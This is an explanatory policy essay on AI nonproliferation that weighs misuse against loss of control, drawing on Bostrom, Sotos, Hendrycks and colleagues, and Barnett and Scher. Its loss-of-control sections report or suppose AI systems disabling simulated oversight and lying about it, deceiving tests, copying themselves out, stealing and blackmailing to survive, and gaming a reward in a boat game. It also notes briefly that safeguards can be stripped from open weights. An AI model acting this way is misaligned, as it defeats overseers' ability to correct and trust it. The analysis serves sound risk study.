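# Misuse and Loss of Control as Grounds for AI Nonproliferation

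## What misuse, loss of control and nonproliferation mean

AI nonproliferation is policy meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities, or the means of making them, from spreading to more actors. The name comes from nuclear policy, as does the basic idea that few actors should have a technology able to kill very large numbers of people. Most advocates of such a policy worry about terrorists or hostile states. Others think the more serious danger is that the companies building the most advanced systems might lose control of them.

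Two imagined cases show the difference between misuse and loss of control. In the first, a terrorist group downloads a capable AI model, removes the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and uses it to help grow a pathogen. In the second, a leading AI company runs its newest model in its own well-guarded data centre, and the model begins to act against its instructions, hides this from the engineers, and copies itself to machines the company isn't monitoring. Either case could end in catastrophe. A ban on publishing such models would hinder the terrorists but would not affect the company, which never published its model. The ban's supporters probably considered that company a safe holder of the technology.

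There is some evidence for both misuse and loss of control. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. They described using major commercial AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks, though she knows of no mass-casualty attack that resulted. For loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The instruction more or less invited this behavior, but no terrorist was directing the models.

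### Threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and therefore where someone could stop it. The last part matters most for policy, because a measure that stops one threat may do nothing about another. For example, a better lock on the front door helps keep out burglars but doesn't fix faulty wiring.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. How much the AI matters depends on its uplift, which is how much more it helps a person do a harmful task than the tools already available. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) extends "misuse" to cover incautious people who cause a disaster by accident. The narrower sense is more useful here because some of the usual remedies, such as vetting customers for bad intentions, only work against people who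 have them.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. If a model breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down the next morning, the episode may be a serious warning, but it is not loss of control, because the engineers could still stop the model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Barnett and Scher set the bar higher still, defining it as humanity losing the ability to steer its future, which is much broader than one company losing control of one system.

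Loss of control can also be passive, which is Bengio and colleagues' term for people handing so many decisions to AI that human control gradually erodes without any system resisting. The dispute over nonproliferation is mostly about active loss of control. One way this could happen is through automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. If that work went faster than people could follow, mistakes in one generation could pass into the next before anyone noticed. The organisations with the most advanced models and the most computing power are best placed to automate AI research, so a policy aimed at other organisations would not cover them.

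The two threat models overlap when someone deliberately releases a powerful, unsafeguarded AI system with orders to survive and spread. This is misuse that leads to loss of control, and keeping such systems away from reckless people would help prevent it. In other cases, the two threats can require different remedies. Barnett and Scher consider a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to take control of its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few others would have the technology, and the risk of loss of control as high. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt, but a less pessimistic reader could still see why the two risks would differ.

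People often conflate misuse with loss of control in public argument. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reports that advocates who talk about terrorists, when pressed, are often at least as worried about AI systems taking over. She suspects they lead with hackers and bioterrorists because that sounds more respectable. If she is right, some proposed policies rest on an argument that their supporters do not find the most pressing.

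### Whose misuse?

Even without loss of control, "misuse" can refer to three quite different users: terrorists, small pariah states and rival great powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "rogue actor" to mean a terrorist group or a small pariah state. The term excludes rival great powers, which the paper proposes to deter. Terrorist groups are hard to deter because they may not care what happens to them after an attack. They have little money and few experts, but AI could supply some of the missing expertise. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and the risk-assessment teams at government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI as a credible concern. A small pariah state has more resources than a terrorist group, including territory, laboratories, a budget and sometimes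 skilled hackers. North Korea, for example, has stolen billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

A great power poses a different problem because it can build the technology itself. The United States and China together control more than two thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models, according to an older count in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Neither can simply deny AI to the other, so proposals for managing their rivalry tend to look like arms control. In 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times described proposals for red lines around nuclear command systems and a military hotline for AI incidents. One of the experts pointed out that a country under attack by an AI system might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack (misuse) or the system had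 malfunctioned (loss of control).

A proposal's potential allies depend on whose use of AI it is meant to prevent. Brookings and Tsinghua University convene a dialogue whose American and Chinese members have asked whether their governments could work together against misuse by non-state actors. That approach would make China a partner, whereas US export controls on AI chips target China. Someone who supports "keeping AI from bad actors" may be agreeing to either policy. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the export controls.

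### Models, weights and chips

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Developers train it by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, which produces much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it. Running the finished model to answer a question, for instance, takes far less processing than training it, although newer models need more than older ones because they work through problems in steps. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web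 browser and letting it pursue a task with little supervision.

Training leaves behind a set of numbers, the model weights, which record the strength of those connections. For most purposes the weights are the model. Whoever holds them can run and alter it without paying for the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, so they are worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. The models most worth protecting are frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, even if its weights stay the same.

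Compute is the processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Many nonproliferation proposals start with chips because they are physical objects that a government can count and only a few companies can make the advanced ones, whereas model weights are information that can be copied perfectly. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of chips, but a single copy of a smaller model may run on a handful, which limits what chip controls can prevent. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble giant clusters.

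Developers give other people access to a model in two main ways. Many keep the weights and let customers send requests to the company's servers, where the company can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Open-weight models greatly benefit poorer institutions. Researchers can study them closely, small firms can adapt them to neglected languages, and hospitals can run them without sending patient data to another company. But once a capable model runs on local hardware, the provider can no longer detect misuse or enforce limits on what the model will answer, a point that the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes about weapons of mass destruction.

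A user can remove the safeguards from published weights without much difficulty, by retraining the model on harmful examples or cutting out the part of it that produces refusals. The Media Line, in *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, reported on a 2026 test in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Full refusals made up 57% of all responses. Two open models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Complying with a request does not necessarily give the user uplift, since the answer may be wrong or freely available elsewhere, but the figures show that refusals offer little protection once the user controls the weights.

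Capabilities can also spread when a model's weights are kept private. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which does not require access to the stronger model's weights. Some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. It can delete the file from its own site and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which will put off casual users, but it cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Nor can it make anyone install a corrected version. A company with a server-based model can block a dangerous ability within a day of discovering it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make the right decision before release, when it knows least about what users will manage to do with the model.

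### Four questions for comparing regimes

Under nuclear nonproliferation, a few states keep nuclear weapons, the others agree to forgo them, and inspectors track the materials needed to make them. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute stresses that this took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, and that it depended heavily on enriched uranium being a physical bottleneck. Advocates of AI nonproliferation see a similar bottleneck in chips. Sceptics answer that AI has nothing like the fairly sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. Some think the whole comparison distracts from more practical rules for particular sectors, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues.

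Whether or not the analogy holds, anyone designing a regime for AI has to answer four questions, and two regimes with the same name may be based on very different answers.

Nuclear nonproliferation restricts everyone except the states that already have the weapon. An AI regime could likewise restrict everyone outside a trusted group of developers and governments. It could also restrict the trusted group itself, but that would be much harder to negotiate because the group includes the powers that would have to enforce the rule.

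Nonproliferation policies could restrict, for example, chips, model weights, access to a running model, or the training of a more capable one. The capability level at which restrictions apply matters as much as what is restricted. Toner distinguishes a fixed-capability target, which is set at one level of ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, from a frontier target, which is defined by whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A regime with a fixed-capability target has to cover every model above the set level, including old and cheap ones, while one with a frontier target can concentrate on a small number of very large projects.

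Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors might visit data centres, or chips might report their own location. What works depends on who is being watched. Toner is pessimistic about such chip features as a defence against terrorists, but thinks that with a lot more technical work they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

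Proposals differ on how long a restriction must last. Once developers have reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so a restriction on a fixed capability gets harder to maintain every year. Toner would accept a delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, during which defences can be built. A restriction that lengthens the buffer by a year or two succeeds if people use the time to stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable software. Barnett and Scher want to halt frontier development until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, and they allow that this could take decades.

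## The argument from misuse to nonproliferation

The misuse argument for AI nonproliferation begins with the claim that AI lowers the skill a person needs to kill on a large scale, which some people want to do. Defences take longer to build than attacks take to prepare, and one successful attack could be catastrophic, so stopping most of them isn't enough. Threats of punishment or retaliation won't reliably deter these people. Governments should therefore limit what they can do by keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from them.

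A weakness in any of these steps changes which policy the argument supports. If AI helps a would-be poisoner little more than a library does, restricting it will impose a heavy burden and prevent little harm. If defences catch up within a year, a one-year restriction will be enough. If the attacker is a government that fears retaliation, threatening it may be easier than controlling the world's chips. If a successful attack would kill dozens of people rather than millions, ordinary policing may be an adequate response, even though it sometimes fails.

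### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, made most of this argument without relying on AI. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and some would have worked it out anyway. Even a government that closed the physics departments could not have collected all the glass. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

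The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's present condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a very wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half for over a decade. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

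The argument depends mostly on a small part of that range of motives. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. Deterrence is inadequate against them, even if the police are certain to catch every one. Persuasion doesn't help much either. He guesses that halving the size of the group would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one willing user would be enough.

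If a technology can do enough harm, it can threaten everyone even when it is quite difficult to use. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a pathogen that could kill billions of people from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is one reason biology gets so much attention in the debate about AI.

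Bostrom is less hopeful about restricting access than advocates of AI nonproliferation are. He thinks it works well when an attack needs something scarce and fails when the ingredients are widely available, like the glass and batteries in his story. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. An AI company that keeps its model's weights and answers requests from its own servers is much like one of those DNA companies. But Bostrom's general solution is surveillance. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would review the recordings, and officers would intervene when someone began to prepare an attack. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom leaves the objections to such a system for others to weigh, but tracking chips and guarding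 model weights seem mild by comparison. Whether these milder measures can work depends on how scarce the inputs to dangerous AI are.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that n people have access to a destructive technology and that each has the same chance p of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular person does not succeed is 1 − p. Since the people act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is therefore

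1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the risk is about 9.5% for 100 people, about 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000. Cutting the number of people from 10,000 to 5,000 would still leave the risk above 99%. Restricting access therefore reduces the risk much more before a capability has spread widely than afterwards.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p, which combines the chances that a person wants to attack, tries to and succeeds. An example from biology shows how much the answer depends on p. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many people could end it. To estimate how many people might be able to use a hypothetical future genetic weapon, Sotos counted the author names that appeared on at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between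 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each of these people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would have an even chance of ending within about four years. At one in a billion, that period would be nearly 4,000 years. The count is also crude, since someone who has published on genetics may not know how to make or deliver a weapon.

People don't all have the same p. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of success and the other 990 have none. The average is still 0.1%, and the yearly risk is 65%, about the same as before, but the uneven distribution makes a large difference for policy. A rule that took the technology away from 900 of the harmless people would reduce n from 1,000 to 100 and leave the risk at 65%. If the rule instead stopped nine of the ten dangerous people and nine-tenths of the others, the risk would fall to 10%, but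 dangerous people may well be the most determined to get around it.

The assumption of independence matters more. If all 1,000 people follow instructions from the same AI model, one mistake in the instructions could make them all fail. Suppose the instructions have a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that with the right instructions each person has a 1% chance of success in a year. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%. If the instructions are right, however, the expected number of successful attacks that year rises from one to ten. Attacks might also cluster because people copy each other. Bostrom expects that a first attack of this kind would show everyone that it could be done, which would raise p for those who had not yet tried.

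Being unsure of p has a similar effect to correlated attempts. If everyone has the same p, but it is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the chance of an attack in the first year is 43%, not 63%. Sotos claims that variation in p around its average always makes a civilisation's prospects worse. That is true if p varies between people who act independently, but not if they all share one unknown value. The formula is more useful for explaining why access matters than for forecasting. AI could increase both of its terms by giving more people the necessary skills and making each attempt more likely to work.

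In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) later used the formula to argue that misuse should take priority over loss of control. He imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year. Civilisation would then have a median remaining life of 231 years, and adding one more biologist would shorten this by 28 days. In his view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, would add just one more threat to the many that already exist. He concludes that governments should first deal with biology and the specialised software that makes it more dangerous.

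This depends on how dangerous the added threat is. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to 50,000 of his biologists. By his formula, adding it to the world of 3,000 biologists would cut civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. He replies that tens of thousands of people are likely to have the means to end civilisation before any such machine exists. If he is wrong about that, the argument for putting misuse first largely fails.

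### Limiting capability instead of intent

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this reasoning to AI most fully. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They would constrain the intent of great powers, chiefly through the threat that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They think rogue actors are too unpredictable for this approach, so they would limit those actors' capabilities instead.

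Bostrom's paper helps to explain the distinction. Only a few states can build the most destructive weapons, so changing the aims of even two or three of them could make a large difference, but nobody can change the aims of every person in the apocalyptic residual. Great powers also have less use for some of the weapons that cause the most concern. In an interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that AI with expert knowledge of biology would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. A country with a nuclear arsenal gains little from a plague it can't control and could lose a great deal if a terrorist group released one. He concludes that the superpowers have good reason to cooperate to keep such capabilities from spreading.

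The claim that deterrence won't work fits terrorist groups better than small pariah states, whose governments usually want to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues do argue that AI could weaken deterrence even against governments by making cyberattacks harder to trace, since a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear. Still, a policy built around people who don't care about punishment may be stricter than necessary for people who do.

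### Three levers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to restrict rogue actors at three points: the chips that train and run AI models, the weights and research secrets that developers hold, and the services through which the public uses AI.

The aim of the first, compute security, is to know where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any intended transfers. Companies with good records might not need a licence, but they would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips in a data centre against its declared inventory, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. They would also confirm the destruction of chips that owners had declared obsolete.

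The chips themselves could help. A chip can estimate its location from the time signals take to travel between it and several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that's usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. A chip could also require regular, cryptographically signed authorization from its supplier and stop working without it. Other settings could prevent it from connecting to unapproved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think much of this could be done by updating the chips' built-in software. They present these measures as a supplement to inspections and don't expect them to be perfect.

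A group that already has a model's weights may need only a few chips to run it, so chip controls depend on someone also keeping the weights from getting out.

That is the purpose of the second lever, information security. Its measures include giving employees access to weights only if they need it, background checks, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and government warnings about how hackers operate. Even people who aren't working for an enemy might leak weights, because they sincerely believe that everyone should have access to AI or that AI systems should be free.

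Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be secure against well-funded terrorists and insiders, but do not want them to try to keep out the most capable states. They believe keeping out a superpower would take years and drive away much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies and many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. The remaining staff might have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks also told Frazier that secrecy between superpowers can itself be dangerous. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another inspect their territory from the air so that none had to assume the worst about the others.

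This makes sense if the main danger is terrorists with biological weapons, who Hendrycks and colleagues think are far more likely than a superpower to use them. It also assumes that a superpower that stole the weights would keep them safe. Its own employees might leak them, or it might give them to an ally with weaker security, and a copy leaked from Beijing would be as useful to a terrorist as one leaked from California. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that self-interest would make China guard its AI as carefully as the United States does, and they point out that the two countries have cooperated before on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

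Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. It would apply once a model reached a threshold such as the ability of an expert virologist. A company could still build such a model and let approved scientists use it on the company's servers. Besides the loss of safeguards and monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a user could train a published model further on virology papers, and that later improvements might make the model more dangerous than it seemed in tests before its release.

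This is a fixed-capability target in Toner's sense, so the ban would have to cover more and more models as virological skill became cheaper to reproduce. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as an expert virologist. A model might answer written questions as well as an expert but be unable to guide an amateur through laboratory work, so the choice of test could determine whether it was legal to publish. The paper models the agreement on the Biological Weapons Convention, but elsewhere it lists that treaty as an example of low control and favors the stronger arrangements for nuclear and chemical weapons.

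The third lever, AI security, applies to models that people use through a company's servers. Developers train the model to refuse requests that would help with terrorism, and separate filters check what users ask and what the model answers. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapons topic. Customer checks would let a company apply the full set of restrictions to an anonymous new account but allow a virologist whose identity and purpose it had confirmed to ask about dangerous pathogens. The company could also close the account of anyone who kept trying to get around its safeguards.

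Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards, partly because much of what officials know about weapons is classified. They prefer legal liability to a licensing system that might quickly go out of date. If a developer's model helped someone cause great harm, the law would presume the developer was partly responsible. In early 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that testing for malicious uses before a release seemed to take about a week and that safeguards for biology were "pretty easy" to add.

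The paper reports that some safeguarded systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through. This is encouraging for a company that can close accounts, since few attackers will get that many tries, but less so if the first person to succeed publishes the method. The paper proposes using several imperfect layers, so that one will catch what another misses. This works well when the layers fail for different reasons. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous requests let through one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same trick defeats them all.

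Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the three levers to work forever. Like Toner, they see restriction as a way to gain time to build defences. Bostrom similarly recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. The extra time is useful only if defenders can use it, which leads to the most disputed step in the argument.

### Does defence lag behind attack?

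Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some technologies should spread freely even though people can misuse them. They think governments should let a technology spread when it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it when it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They say that AI is "often" offence-dominant, but their evidence concerns only biology and critical infrastructure. Judging all of AI together would hide large differences between these fields and ordinary software.

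Biology is the best case for restriction. A pathogen spreads by itself once released, while a defence has to reach people one at a time. AI might help scientists design a vaccine in days, but companies would still have to test it, manufacture it in huge quantities and get it to people who may not want it. Doctors still have no cure for many viruses that have been around for centuries. Sotos also draws on a theorem from computer science, arguing that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-replicating invader, just as no program can stop every possible computer virus. He isn't sure that the theorem strictly applies. Even if it does, it doesn't prove much, because a treatment can be well worth having without stopping every imaginable pathogen.

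Some defences also work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Good masks and clean indoor air reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered, and governments can buy the equipment in advance. Attackers still have to do difficult physical work, even with advice from an AI model. These defences and difficulties make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't give defenders much reason to want the weights of an expert virology model made public. A vaccine laboratory can use the same model through a company that has verified the laboratory's identity.

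Defenders of power grids and water systems can take years to fix known software flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that some of this software goes unpatched for decades. A plant may have to run without interruption, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or a newer version may not work with the rest of the equipment. If AI finds a flaw and publishes it, an attacker can use it the same day, but the operator may have to wait until the next planned shutdown to fix it. Attackers also need only one flaw that the operator has missed.

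The possible harm, however, is usually smaller than in a pandemic. A contaminated water supply could kill many people in one city, but it won't infect the next city. A coordinated attack on a large grid would be much worse because damaged transformers can take years to replace, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could make such attacks easier to coordinate. Still, operators can disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet, keep spare parts and train staff to run a plant by hand. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. The premise that defence lags is very plausible for infrastructure, but the premise that one successful attack would be a global catastrophe is much weaker than for a contagious disease.

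Defenders may have the advantage in software that developers update often. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite the Chrome web browser as a more resilient case. Its developers have the source code and can use an AI model to look for flaws before they release a new version. When they find one, a single fix can protect a very large number of users within days. An attacker with the same model has to find a flaw they missed and exploit it before the next update. The advantage is incomplete because some users postpone updates and an attacker can study a fix to learn what it corrected. Many small software projects also have no one with the time to deal with a long list of flaws. But where users install updates quickly, attackers have only a short time to exploit a flaw before a fix permanently removes it.

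### The case for wide access

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, advocates of a hands-off policy say that developers should publish advanced models freely because AI favours defence and restrictions would concentrate power in too few hands. Hendrycks and colleagues too quickly dismiss this view as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security.

Far more people want to protect computers, hospitals and water supplies than want to attack them. Many of the defenders work for small organisations that can't pay for the best commercial service and might not have the paperwork to qualify for special access. If attackers obtain a model anyway, through theft or by training their own, a restriction will mainly have deprived law-abiding people of a means of defence. Published weights also let outside researchers look for dangers that the developer missed or preferred not to mention.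 If only a few companies had access to the best defensive tools, they could decide whom to protect.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that defenders have the harder task, since they must deal with every weakness and an attacker needs only one. Having many more defenders can't help much if the obstacle is vaccine production or a power station that can't be shut down for repairs. They also argue that people can get most of the benefits through controlled access. For example, a virologist can consult a model on a company's servers without the weights being public.

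Nobody can undo the publication of weights, so controlled access also leaves more room to correct mistakes. A company that refuses access to a legitimate hospital can grant it later. This argument is strong where a single misuse could cause a pandemic, but weaker for finding flaws in frequently updated software, where delaying access also leaves users exposed and the damage from one attack is usually limited. By the paper's own test, governments should therefore restrict expert help with pathogens much more readily than help with securing a web browser.

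A general-purpose model makes this difficult in practice because the same weights may contain both programming and virological skill. A developer that keeps the weights private can offer the programming help to everyone and reserve the virology for approved customers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can use all of the model's abilities. Under the proposed ban, a developer with a model excellent at both would have to remove the virological skill so thoroughly that users couldn't restore it, or keep the weights private and deny small defenders a copy.

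## The argument from loss of control

Chip tracking, information security and customer checks keep dangerous AI in the hands of companies that governments trust, but people who worry most about loss of control think the danger could begin inside those companies. Developers can't yet reliably give an advanced AI system the aims they want, or check what aims it has. More capable systems may be harder to correct if their aims are wrong, and competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway. A catastrophe could therefore start with the developer of the most advanced system, even if all its staff mean well and no terrorist gains access to the system.

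Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the "default" outcome if someone builds superintelligence soon. They think the result would be about as bad whether China or the United States built it first, because either country's system would probably have the wrong aims and could cause human extinction. Someone who mainly wants to keep AI out of hostile hands would find it hard to agree that it matters so little who builds it.

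However, their paper is a research agenda for AI governance and does not argue at length that loss of control is likely. They refer readers to earlier technical work for that argument and admit that nobody knows exactly how hard it is to give AI systems the right aims.

### Why a well-meaning developer might fail

An AI system can end up with the wrong aim even in a simple game. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt most of the loss-of-control argument, describe an AI agent in a boat-racing game in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The agent's designers wanted it to win, but they rewarded it with points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

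Anyone watching the game could see that mistake, but a similar one would be harder to see in a system that runs a computer network or does scientific research, especially if the system behaves differently when people are checking its work. Training a model by reward doesn't tell developers why it produced a good output. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such training to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the two methods together give reasonable but imperfect control over current systems. But TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models."

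A developer that can't verify a model's aims can still correct its behaviour if someone notices the fault and can retrain the model or shut it down. Greater capability could make this harder. A model good at deception might pass its tests, and one good at hacking might copy itself to other machines. Barnett and Scher also expect competition to favour systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They think AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a decade, which would leave people little time to learn from mistakes.

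This is the least certain part of the argument, since nobody has a superintelligent system to test. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, has said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. That is a reason for caution, but it is little help in predicting how a particular machine would behave.

Competition discourages caution because safety checks slow development. Tests use chips that could otherwise train the next model, and if people review every step of an AI system's research, the work can go no faster than they can read. If a company finds an ambiguous warning sign in its newest model and pauses for six months to investigate, a less careful rival may take the lead. The company can therefore tell itself that pressing on is the responsible choice, and its rivals can reason the same way.

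Governments might take even larger risks. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind a rival.

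### Three paths

Hendrycks and colleagues direct their nonproliferation proposals at rogue actors, but they also describe three ways people could lose control of AI: gradual dependence on automation, deliberate release of a dangerous agent, and automated AI research.

People could come to depend on AI gradually, starting with systems that write emails and handle routine paperwork. Later, AI systems might supervise departments and run supply chains too complicated for any manager to follow. A firm that refused to use them would lose business to firms that used them, and an army that refused would be weaker than its enemies. Over time, people would lose the skills they needed to take the work back. They could still switch the systems off in principle, but doing so would be ruinous, like shutting down a power grid.

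Keeping AI from terrorists wouldn't prevent this, because the customers are ordinary businesses and government departments. But the process would be slow enough for people to notice, and they could practise working without the systems or refuse to automate certain decisions.

The second path needs only one person willing to release a capable agent without safeguards. Someone has already tried this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a much more capable agent ordered to "survive and spread". It might copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money to buy more computing power, and blackmail people who got in its way. They even imagine it hijacking humanoid robots to make and spread biological weapons, though this would require much better robots than the prototypes they describe.

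Such a release would be both misuse and loss of control, because the person responsible might be no more able to stop the agent than anyone else. Nonproliferation would help prevent it, and can also reduce the risk from people who mean no harm. Barnett and Scher point out that a model that is useful for AI research can be dangerous to spread even if it has no direct use as a weapon. More groups could then work at the frontier, and it would be harder to get them all to stop. Stolen weights would similarly bring new competitors into the race. Someone who cares only about loss of control therefore has a reason to support secure data centres, but would also want restrictions on the companies that own them.

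Hendrycks and colleagues sound most like Barnett and Scher when they discuss automated AI research. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. They suppose that overall progress would speed up by much less, perhaps tenfold, but this would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

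The safeguards would have to improve just as quickly, and AI systems would have to do much of that work. A developer could cut the systems off from outside networks, use lie detectors on their internal activity, and have them check one another's code. But it couldn't safely rehearse the later stages at full scale, because a failed rehearsal might itself be the disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people began this process at full speed with today's best safeguards, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". They would rely mainly on rival states to deter one another from trying it.

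Research without human involvement goes well beyond engineers using AI to write code. Companies may be moving in that direction. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He has unusually good information about this, but he also runs one of the companies whose progress he is describing.

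### The formula applied to developers

The formula for the chance of at least one successful attack, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also works for developers. Let n be the number of frontier developers and p the chance that each one has a fatal failure in a given year, meaning that it loses control of a system with catastrophic results. With five developers and an independent 2% chance for each, the yearly risk is

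1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 9.6%

Removing a thousand would-be terrorists would leave this figure unchanged, because none of them is a frontier developer. Cutting each developer's risk from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the total to about 1%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64% at the higher rate and just under 10% at the lower one.

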